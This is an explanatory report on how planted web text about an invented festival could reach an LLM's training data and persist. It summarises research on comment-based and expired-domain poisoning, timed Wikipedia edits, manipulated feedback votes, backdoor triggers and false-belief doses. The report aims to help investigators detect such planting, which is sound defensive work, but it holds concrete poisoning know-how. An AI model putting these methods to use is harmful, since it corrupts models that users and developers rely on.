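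The estimate may also overstate the poster's chance of success. It counts every page with comments as open, but in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without an account. If only those pages counted, the chance would fall to 0.03% and the number of pages would rise to about 820,000. Requiring an account makes posting harder but not impossible, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates. Moderators and spam filters would reduce the chance further, but stored copies of pages don't show how often they block or remove comments.

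Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. To reach 0.13%, someone would have to post on every page in Common Crawl that has comments. The comparison indicates how much text could be planted through comments, but no one has run a campaign of that size.

### When the investigator already has the page

If the investigator has found a comment about the Lantern Weighing on a forum page that the Common Crawl index lists, P(injectable) becomes 1. The chance that the comment reached a corpus like Dolma 3 then rises to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

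If the forum is in English, the chance is higher still. The English filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, presumably because many were in other languages, and an ordinary English page should almost always pass. Leaving out that filter gives 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471, or about 10%. This figure is rough because it assumes that the rule-based filters remove English pages at the same rate as other pages.

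The festival is the main content of its page on the Quennock village website. Extraction software is designed to keep main content, so 71.9% is probably too low an estimate for that page. Because the Dolma 3 tools are public, an investigator can run them on an archived copy and replace these averages with a result for the page itself. Even if the page passes, a company with private filters could still have removed it.

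### Rewriting and advertisements

Some developers use another language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Less natural text mostly disappeared, with random characters surviving in 1.2% of documents, repeated instructions in 1.0%, and a backdoor's trigger string in 6.7%.

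Rewriting therefore removes most backdoor text but only about a third of false claims. Rewriting every document would reduce the 0.13% estimate to about 0.09%. The test claims were about real companies, so it is unclear how often a rewriting model would keep an unfamiliar name like Quennock. Rewriting also changes the wording, which is another reason to search a corpus for the name instead of a sentence from the planted page.

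Advertisements turned out to be an ineffective way to plant text. Websites commonly leave an empty space that an advertising network fills when a visitor's browser loads the page, and Common Crawl copies the page before that happens. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising spaces in its data. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, and most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text isn't part of the page. About 5.6% of the spaces did contain text, but in the cases they inspected it was stray program code or topic suggestions from Google. They didn't study sponsored articles, which could still get through because site owners approve and publish them like other content.

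### How far the estimate applies to other models

HalfLife simulates one open pipeline. Other developers set different thresholds, and changing any threshold changes the result. Still, *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer pipeline, describes the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. The order of the steps can vary, though. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates across 101 crawls, then added quality measurements to every document, then filtered for quality and English. Estimates for other open corpora may well be similar, but nobody has published the equivalent calculation for them.

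Commercial models are harder to assess. Graf and colleagues use Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' own crawlers, which may visit different sites, return more or less often and filter differently. If a company removes comment sections before training, the estimate for comments would be close to zero.

The one check against a real corpus comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which studies Nepenthes, a program that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated pages. Two Common Crawl releases contained 36 pages from one such maze. The researchers searched the matching part of FineWeb, an open training corpus, and found one of the 36 among more than 443 million documents. It included a nonsensical passage about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, yet the language filter scored the page as English with 0.985 confidence.

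One in 36 is 2.8%, close to HalfLife's 5.5% for the filtering stage, but with a single success the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%. The test also used nonsense, which a pipeline may treat differently from a readable page about a village festival. Still, the result shows that unwanted text can get through an actual pipeline as well as a simulated one.

### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

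Earlier work found narrower ways to get planted content into training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets that list only web addresses, so that each user has to download the content again. When a listed domain's registration expires, someone else can buy the domain and serve different content from the same address. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, would have cost $60. They bought some expired domains to count downloads but served no images from them, and they found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness.

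The second weakness is that developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a snapshot can include a false edit that volunteers reverse soon afterward. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

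Since then, the maintainers of six image datasets have added cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still lacked them. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. Carlini and colleagues recommended that it randomise the order of the snapshots or hold them back until editors had reviewed recent changes, but they don't report that it did either.

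Neither weakness matters much for Dolma 3. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can't alter earlier copies. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023 and makes up 0.04% of its training tokens. A false Wikipedia article from 2024 could not have reached the model through that text, although a crawler might have copied it as an ordinary web page.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

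An invention can also reach a model without appearing on a web page. Many chatbots let users approve or reject a reply, and developers may use these votes in post-training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether votes could teach a model about two invented animals, the wag and the drizzle.

Users can't write the chatbot's replies, so the experimenters simulated a user who asked the model to choose at random between two sentences. The first described the wag as an animal from the African jungle, and the second denied that it was a recognised species. The user approved the first sentence, which was false, when the model chose it. The experimenters then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 200 of these votes and 1,800 ordinary ones. The training method, KTO, makes approved replies more probable and rejected ones less probable.

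| Planted votes | Type of question | Replies with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | Choice of two statements | 5% |
| 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two statements | 51% |
| 200 of 2,000, with the target question in the prompt | Choice of two statements | 65% |
| Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open question | No effect |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |

The model had clearly changed, but 51% is about what guessing between two statements would produce, so it may have stopped rejecting the wag without coming to accept it. The open-ended questions support this cautious reading, because the planted votes had no effect on answers to "What is a wag?" until their number was very large. The 16% also comes from what Hillel and colleagues call preliminary experiments.

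The limit seems to come from what a user can do, since the training method itself can teach false claims well. When the researchers put false replies directly into the training data, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Ordinary user access had a weaker effect with DPO, another common training method. Hillel and colleagues report 11% on multiple-choice questions, measured relative to the original model, and 5% on open ones.

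Planted votes made up at least 10% of the data in the wag experiments, which is a lot for one user of a popular chatbot to supply. But a larger pool of honest votes may not be much protection. In a test with false financial news, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were none. The test used multiple-choice questions about real companies and institutions, and the models were small. Commercial developers may also screen votes in ways that outsiders can't examine.

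Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in the wag experiments, so routine testing would probably miss the invention. An investigator who suspects this route should ask both multiple-choice and open questions, with invented control names for each. If a model gives consistent, unusual details about something that appears on no web page, votes are one possible source, as is other private training data. Only the developer has the voting records needed to check.

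## How repetition writes an invented entity into a model

A planted page that is crawled and passes the filters exposes a model to the invention at least once, but a model usually retains little from one exposure. Whether the Lantern Weighing becomes part of the model's parametric knowledge depends largely on how soon the next exposure follows. The model's ability to answer questions about it also depends on how much the wording varies from page to page.

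Chang and colleagues measured this step by step in 2024 on two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Both are small and old by now, so the general pattern is more likely than the exact numbers to apply to a current chatbot.

### Ten exposures to a government of Mars

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist. One describes the Zorgon-Calidus government, the fortieth government of Mars. It takes office on 5 Outcrop 6678, hands power to the planet's 50 provinces and opens embassies on two of Jupiter's moons.

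The researchers then took copies of OLMo saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, and resumed pretraining on the original data with the invented passages mixed in. Each training step (one adjustment of the weights) used a batch of about 4 million tokens, so a passage was a tiny part of its batch.

They divided the passages into three groups of 40. The model trained on ten identical copies of each passage in the first group, with 100 steps between repeats. It trained on ten differently worded versions of each passage in the second group, at the same intervals, and on each passage in the third group only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps.

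To follow what the model learned, the researchers wrote 15 test sentences for each passage and measured the log probability of the closing phrase. There were three kinds of test sentence:

| Kind of probe | What the model has to do | End of an example, with the measured phrase in bold |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Complete a sentence from the passage | "political reform under **Zorgon's leadership**" |
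| Semantic | Complete the same sentence in other words | "political transformation during **Zorgon's leadership**" |
| Compositional | Combine facts from several sentences | "a formal agreement termed **the Mars–Ganymede Pact**" |

### The gain from each exposure and how it fades

Log probability jumped after every exposure, most for memorisation and least for compositional probes. The peak came a few steps late, because the training software spreads the effect of each batch over the steps that follow. Chang and colleagues looked for it within 50 steps and defined effectivity as the rise from just before an exposure to that peak. With ℓ for the log probability of the measured phrase:

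effectivity = ℓ(peak after this exposure) − ℓ(just before this exposure)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the last peak:

retainability(*t*) = [ℓ(*t* steps after last peak) − ℓ(before first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before first exposure)]

A value of 1 means the whole gain remains, and 0 means the phrase is as improbable as it was at the start.

Suppose a model initially gives "Quennock" a log probability of −13.8, or about one in a million. Nine exposures and some forgetting bring it to −10.4, and the tenth lifts it to a peak of −7.8. The effectivity of the tenth exposure is −7.8 − (−10.4) = 2.6, and the total gain is −7.8 − (−13.8) = 6.0. If the log probability later falls to −11.7, then 2.1 of the 6.0 gain remains, so retainability is 0.35.

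Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points lay close to a straight line:

change in retainability ≈ −*a* × log(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

They call this a power law, although a straight line on that plot is strictly a logarithmic relationship. The decay constant *a* is the share of the peak gain that disappears each time the number of steps grows tenfold. For exact sentences that the 7-billion-weight model had trained on ten times in identical form, *a* was 0.25 when they started from the 500-billion-token copy. The fitted line reached zero at roughly 25,000 steps. Applied to the Quennock example, those two values give:

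| Steps after the last peak | Share of the gain left | Log probability of "Quennock" | Chance of "Quennock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −7.8 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100 | 60% | −10.2 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 35% | −11.7 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | −13.2 | 1 in 540,000 |
| 25,000 | 0% | −13.8 | 1 in a million |

Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the gains faded faster. For the same version of the larger model, the decay constants were 0.25 for identical copies and 0.21 for paraphrases on memorisation probes, and 0.20 and 0.15 on compositional ones. By the end of the run, the two groups had reached similar levels. Chang and colleagues suggest the faster fading is one reason removing duplicates from training data improves models.

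That difference isn't consistent across models and batch sizes. In the smaller model at the same stage of pretraining, paraphrases faded slightly faster than identical copies on two kinds of probe and equally fast on the third. The difference also largely disappeared when the researchers trained the larger model with smaller batches.

Each exposure had a stronger effect on the larger model than on the smaller one. But the copy that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than the copy that had trained on 170 billion. It did forget text repeated word for word more slowly, and Chang and colleagues traced this to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights and which developers usually lower during pretraining. When the researchers gave all three copies the same learning rate, the advantage disappeared. A model should therefore retain more of a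 page about Quennock that comes up near the end of pretraining than of the same page near the beginning, because the learning rate is lower and less text follows.

### When the next exposure comes too late

These measurements imply a limit on how far apart exposures can be and still add up. Suppose one page about Quennock raises the log probability by 2.6, and the gain fades as in the table above. If a second page follows after 100 steps, about 1.6 of the first gain is left, and the total gain rises to 4.2. If it follows after 1,000 steps, the total reaches only 3.5. After 25,000 steps none of the first gain is left, so pages spaced that far apart would never raise the total above 2.6, however many there were.

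Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending each line to the point where retainability reaches zero. For the larger model, starting from the 500-billion-token copy, their estimates convert to these numbers of tokens:

| Kind of probe | Ten identical copies | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 105 billion | 234 billion |
| Semantic | 95 billion | 87 billion |
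| Compositional | 209 billion | 759 billion |

The estimates for the smaller model at the same stage range from 13 billion to 52 billion tokens, so it would need more frequent repetition.

All these figures are extrapolations. The researchers followed forgetting for about 1,500 steps, but even the shortest threshold in the table is more than 20,000. They never tested exposures more than 100 steps apart, and they warn that the real threshold may differ from their estimates and vary with the type of fact. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the slope of a line also produces a large error in the number of tokens.

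The threshold also depends on batch size, the amount of text a model processes for each weight update. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, their estimate of the threshold for memorisation after identical copies fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Measured in updates, it fell much less, from about 25,000 to 11,000. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, and large batches protect a rare fact because each update covers more text. An investigator can't work out a model's threshold from the size of its training corpus alone.

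A rough calculation still shows why four pages about the Lantern Weighing are unlikely to be enough. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, they would be about 1.25 trillion tokens apart on average. If the threshold were 100 billion tokens, the model would have lost what it gained from one page before it reached the next in most cases. Reducing the average spacing to 100 billion tokens would take 50 exposures. Because developers shuffle the data, some pages would fall closer together by chance, and one might come up just before training ended.

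Exposures aren't the same as web pages, either, because developers remove duplicates and may repeat high-quality documents.

*Hubble*, a newer set of models released with a paper of the same name (2025), supports the general picture. It includes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with or without inserted text. The main experiment established that the same inserted text leaves a weaker memory in a model with a larger training set, an effect the paper calls dilution. We would expect this from the threshold, because the same number of copies are five times further apart in five times as much text.

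The other project, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), addresses a gap in the work of Chang and colleagues, who measured log probability but didn't check whether the models would state the invented facts. The researchers used four of the same fictional texts while training a newer model, OLMo-2-1B-Exp. Every 1,000 steps, a control program compared the model's score on a knowledge probe with a target of 0.08 and changed the number of paraphrases in the training data accordingly. The researchers had chosen that target after preliminary runs in which they compared probe scores with the model's ability to answer questions correctly. The finished model had acquired the facts, so adjusting the number of paraphrases to offset forgetting can keep an invention in a model through training.

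How well a model recalls a real fact also depends on how often that fact appears in its training data. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) found that small models answered questions about common facts far more accurately than questions about rare ones, and that larger models did better than small ones on the rare facts.

### Reciting a page and answering a question

Varied wording matters most for the step from verbatim to factual memorisation, which a model needs to make before it can answer users' questions.

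The clearest demonstration comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half, whom the models had seen only in biographies.

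When each person had a single biography, the models predicted its facts with more than 99% accuracy as they read through the text, but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. That rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. Repeating the same text did not have this effect, even in a larger model, which still scored close to zero after going through each single biography 1,350 times.

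Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason by training a simple classifier to read facts from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had stored the employer as what follows a certain birth date, city and university, and a question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply that sequence. The only fact the models recalled fairly often, with 33% accuracy, was the birth date, which always came directly after the name.

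After the model had trained on five varied biographies of a person, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the model had processed the person's name. Changing the wording and order had broken the link between each fact and the sentences before it, so the name was the only reliable cue.

The same could happen with the Lantern Weighing. If a model has trained many times on a single description, it may have stored the loaves of bread only as the continuation of a sentence about households in October. An investigator with an open model should therefore test it both by giving it the beginning of a planted sentence and by asking a plain question. If it completes the sentence but can't answer the question, it has stored the page in a form that few users would trigger.

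When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some people varied biographies, the models also became better at answering questions about the others. Web text could have a similar effect, because it describes thousands of real festivals in many different ways. A model that learns from these descriptions to attach facts to festival names could do the same for a festival that appears in only one wording. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining also helped, raising accuracy to 86.6% even with single biographies, and web text contains plenty of questions and answers.

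The exact accuracies may not carry over to other models. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), studies that use different corpora and models often produce conflicting findings about the role of pretraining data.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested varied documents on newer models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and two generations of Google's Gemma. They wrote about each invented event in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They also made fact sheets that listed the people, places and details. The training data was 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text.

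Models trained on the varied documents improved at multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models improved more. Training on the fact sheets helped least, although the models memorised them almost completely. There were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models trained on each sheet many more times, and the experiment can't separate the effects of low variety and heavy repetition. When invented text made up half or all of the training data, the models seemed to start reciting it without first learning to generalise.

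Scores also rose for events the models had never trained on, almost as much as for the events in the training data. A multiple-choice test about Quennock therefore needs matching questions about the control festivals.

### Facts that contradict common knowledge

Models retain some invented facts longer than others after the same number of exposures. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with "Outlandish", a set of five false paragraphs, each with a few keywords that contradict common knowledge in their context. One states that mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago.

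The researchers wrote 200 rewordings of each paragraph. For comparison, they also wrote "mundane" versions that used the same keywords in sensible places, and jumbled versions with the words in random order. They then fine-tuned PaLM-8B, a Google model, on ordinary instructions, replacing some of the training examples with one of these texts. They continued the fine-tuning without the texts and checked whether the model could still predict the keywords.

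The model retained the contradictory paragraphs for at least 10,000 further steps, and the researchers' summary puts retention at tens of thousands of steps. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much faster. After only ten presentations of a contradictory paragraph, it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. When the researchers spread the presentations out, one every 1,200 steps was enough for the model to recall the keywords perfectly. They found similar persistence in models with 128 million to 24 billion weights and in Gemma-2B.

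These durations are counted in much smaller steps than those in the OLMo experiments. Most of the PaLM runs used batches of two examples, so 10,000 steps covered only 20,000 examples, about as many text sequences as OLMo processes in ten steps. Although the durations look much longer than OLMo's, the memories in PaLM had survived very little text. In steps, 10,000 is close to the 11,000 that Chang and colleagues estimated for small batches, so the two results may be similar. The comparison is rough because the models, learning rates and tests all differed.

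The Lantern Weighing doesn't contradict anything a model has learned, but weighing lanterns against bread is an unexpected detail. If the result with five paragraphs holds more widely, a model could retain the detail about bread longer than the ordinary facts around it. That would help an investigator looking for planted details.

This result and the finding of Slocum and colleagues that plausible false claims take hold better than implausible ones can both hold, because the two studies measured different things. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model treats a claim as true in its answers, while Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can predict certain words. A model could keep producing "loaves of bread" after "paper lanterns" and still express doubt when someone asks whether the festival exists.

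### Spillover into unrelated answers

After training on the false paragraph about mammals, PaLM-8B began giving the number 79 in answers about how fast mammals run and how far they travel. The researchers called this priming, a psychology term for how one experience influences a person's response to the next.

In a larger follow-up, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested 1,320 texts, one at a time, on PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, all of them colours, places, jobs or foods. The researchers measured how much more probable the keyword became in unrelated sentences on the same theme:

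priming score = average of [P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training]

A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as probable on average. After training on a text that associated the colour vermilion with joy, a model generated the claim that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion, and it used the same word for sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker in sentences on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

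Sun and colleagues (2025) could predict how much a keyword would spill over into other answers from the probability the model gave it in its original context before training. Spillover was very small unless that probability was below about 1 in 1,000. This relationship appeared after the model had trained on a text only three times, with 20 steps between presentations.

To test whether surprise causes priming, researchers rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword easier to predict. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, although the models still learned the original texts. How surprise leads to priming is still unclear. Priming rose together with memorisation during the first few training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

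Spillover complicates the comparison with control names. Suppose a model has trained on the pages about Quennock and an investigator asks it about the Thimble Burning in Ostrick, a festival that nobody planted. The model might mention loaves of bread there too, which could lead the investigator to conclude that bread was a common guess. Asking an older version of the model, from before the pages went online, would help distinguish a common guess from spillover. If the older version never mentions bread and the newer one mentions it for several festivals, training is a likely explanation.

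Spillover may also help distinguish training from retrieval. When Sun and colleagues (2025) put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker. This is only supporting evidence, because some keywords still showed the link.

A developer can suppress spillover without removing the invented entity from the model. In PaLM-2, discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the weights reduced the median priming score by 96% but left the model's memory of the text largely intact. If a model has stopped mentioning bread in its answers about other festivals, an investigator still needs to ask about the Lantern Weighing by name, because the model may still remember it.

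Wrong answers about real festivals can also come from forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the false statements that follow fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to the model forgetting older ones. Its researchers measured this by leaving facts the model already knew well out of the fine-tuning data, then testing the model on them afterwards. An investigator can do something similar by asking both versions of a model about real festivals. If the newer version's wrong answers mention weighing or bread, the planted text is probably the cause, but if the errors are unrelated to that text, forgetting is more likely.

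## Counting how many documents are enough

Suppose an investigator has found 30 different pages about the Lantern Weighing, each about 500 tokens long, and has good reason to think that all of them reached a training corpus. No published figure shows whether 30 pages are enough. The target of 250 documents for planted comments comes from an experiment on backdoors, and experiments with false claims have used between 26,000 and 100 million planted tokens.

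### The experiment behind the number 250

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in the text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

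Each planted document opened with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A model that picked up the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. To test for this, the researchers had each model continue 300 unfamiliar passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity comes from the average log probability of the tokens in a text:

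perplexity = exp(−average of log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 planted documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size.

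The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Charts in Anthropic's account of the experiment narrow it down a little by plotting perplexity against the number of planted documents a model had trained on so far. Perplexity rose sharply after about 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model and after only 100 to 125 in the two largest, so 100 documents may have been slightly too few for those two.

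### Why the count mattered more than the share

Earlier experiments usually held the poison rate fixed, meaning the planted share of all training tokens. If that rate decided the outcome, the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest model, would have needed about 5,400 planted documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest model.

The comparison between model sizes doesn't prove that the share of planted documents is irrelevant. The larger models trained on more ordinary text, which could dilute the planted documents, but they may also have learned more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Comparisons between models of the same size avoid this problem. When Souly and colleagues gave the same model half or twice the standard amount of text, the share of planted text varied fourfold, but the backdoor still appeared after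 roughly the same number of planted documents.

Their fine-tuning experiment covered a much wider range, from 1,000 to 100,000 ordinary examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and success depended mainly on the number of planted examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

In a third setting, the researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had trained on the same number of planted examples switched about equally often, even though the examples' share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But the model needed more planted examples in total when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on planted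 examples, however many each update covers. Fifty pages spread across 50 batches would therefore probably have more effect than 50 pages in one batch.

The ordinary text probably mattered so little because it never contained the trigger. It could weaken the link between the trigger and gibberish, but it never taught the model another response to the trigger. Ordinary text doesn't mention the Lantern Weighing either, so the number of documents could matter more than their share of the training data for an invented festival too.

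Forgetting should still limit how thinly the documents can be spread. In 260 billion tokens, 250 documents are on average about a billion tokens apart. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, they would be 20 billion apart. Chang and colleagues estimate that in this range, a small model starts to lose what it gained from one exposure before the next. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models.

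### Gibberish and false facts

As a count for a backdoor, 250 is not a known threshold for a false fact.

Teaching a model about the Lantern Weighing could take more documents than the backdoor, because the model has to connect the name with a village, a month and loaves of bread, and retrieve them when a user asks in words that no page used. For the backdoor, a model has to recognise one fixed string and needn't remember the content of any document, since the gibberish was random. But the festival could also take fewer documents, because a description of a village festival is ordinary text, while gibberish is very different from everything else a model has learned to write.

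The amount required varies with the behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of text in the pretraining data of different models, then post-trained the models as assistants. One million tokens of gibberish documents were enough to create a backdoor that remained after post-training. For a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, 100 million tokens produced no measurable loss of safety. The researchers note that their models may have been too weak to learn that behaviour because they were trained on only 5% of the usual amount of text.

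The two teams' gibberish results agree fairly well when measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues failed with about 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at 1 million but not at 100,000.

### False comparisons in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues also planted false and biased claims, an attack they call belief manipulation. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of things to compare on a fact, such as the areas of Texas and California. For each pair they wrote 40 short training dialogues in which the assistant always favoured the same side, which for the factual pairs was the wrong one. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted.

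The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers to a new question about the same pair. After post-training, the models consistently favored the planted answers for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas has an area of 121,500 square miles and California 126,500, although Texas is by far the larger state.

The experiment can't establish a threshold because every run used the same dose. That dose was also very large, since a 0.1% share was 100 million tokens, or about 1 million for each pair if the researchers divided it evenly. There were only 4,000 different dialogues, so the model must have trained on each of them hundreds of times. The researchers tested smaller doses only for gibberish.

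For the Lantern Weighing, one million tokens would equal 2,000 pages of 500 tokens each. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, 2,000 pages would have a similar effect if the number of pages is what matters, but it would take 100,000 if their share of the training text matters, because one million tokens were 0.001% of the original training text.

Graf and colleagues did vary the amount of planted text. They used three pairs of real companies from the same experiment, including Boeing and Airbus, and trained a separate model for each pair on texts that favoured one of the two companies. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Without planted text, the models preferred the chosen company between 52% and 55% of the time.

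The models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the number of planted tokens follows from the model's size and the poison rate:

planted tokens ≈ 40 × number of weights × poison rate

For the smallest model and the lowest rate, this gives 40 × 65 million × 0.00001 = 26,000 tokens. The table shows how many percentage points the score rose before post-training, with the number of planted tokens in brackets.

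| Model size | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (26,000) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | +4.7 (60,000) | +16.0 (600,000) | +20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | +6.5 (104,000) | +15.1 (1 million) | +19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | +11.1 (284,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) |

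At the lowest rate, the effect is almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. This could be because the bigger model learns more from each text, or because it trained on 20 times as many planted tokens. Comparing models at a fixed rate can't separate these explanations, because the number of planted tokens grows with the size of the training set.

Comparing cells with similar token counts suggests that, below the plateau near 20 points, the number of planted tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the training data does. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved the 709-million-weight model by 11.1, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its training data. At 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens, the same two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match is looser for the 150-million and 1.3-billion-weight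 models, which moved by 16.0 and 11.2 points after 600,000 and 520,000 tokens. Model size still differs within each comparison, so this is weaker evidence than the runs in which Souly and colleagues changed only the amount of ordinary text.

The smallest shift, 3 points, is also close to the limit of what the test can detect. With 20 test sentences for each pair of companies, it corresponds to about two comparisons out of 60. The 26,000 tokens came from repeating a small number of documents. Each model trained on 40 planted texts of perhaps 50 or 60 tokens each, so it saw each text about a dozen times, for roughly 500 exposures in total.

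Graf and colleagues also tested planted text without the labels that mark a chat transcript. At a rate of 0.1%, the models moved by 17 to 21 points in every format. Searching a corpus only for text that looks like a chatbot conversation would therefore miss material that can affect a model just as much.

### True text that competes with the false version

Ordinary text did little to weaken the gibberish backdoor, but text that contradicts a planted claim may have a much stronger effect. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on short texts about 52 factual questions, such as which animal runs fastest. Some texts gave the right answer (the cheetah) and others a plausible wrong one (the tiger). The mixture contained no unrelated text.

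| False share of the texts | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

The abstract gives the figure of more than 55% for all shares from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show that at 50%, more answers still matched the true version than the planted one. At most of these shares, between 25% and 35% of answers matched neither version, so the false texts mainly replaced right answers with wrong ones and didn't make the models noticeably less decisive.

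The researchers also tracked the difference in log probability between the true and false answers:

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

A negative ΔLL means the model assigns a higher likelihood to the false answer than to the true one. When all the texts were false, ΔLL changed visibly after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens, which is only about 1,900 tokens for each of the 52 questions.

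The runs lasted 12,000 steps, or about 1.2 million tokens at the same rate. When 10% of the text was false, a model had trained on about 120,000 tokens of false text by the end, slightly more than had produced the visible change when no true text was present. Yet it gave few wrong answers. This comparison is only suggestive because it mixes two measures, ΔLL and written answers, but it fits the idea that the share of false text matters when the other text contradicts the claim, and matters much less when the other text is about something else.

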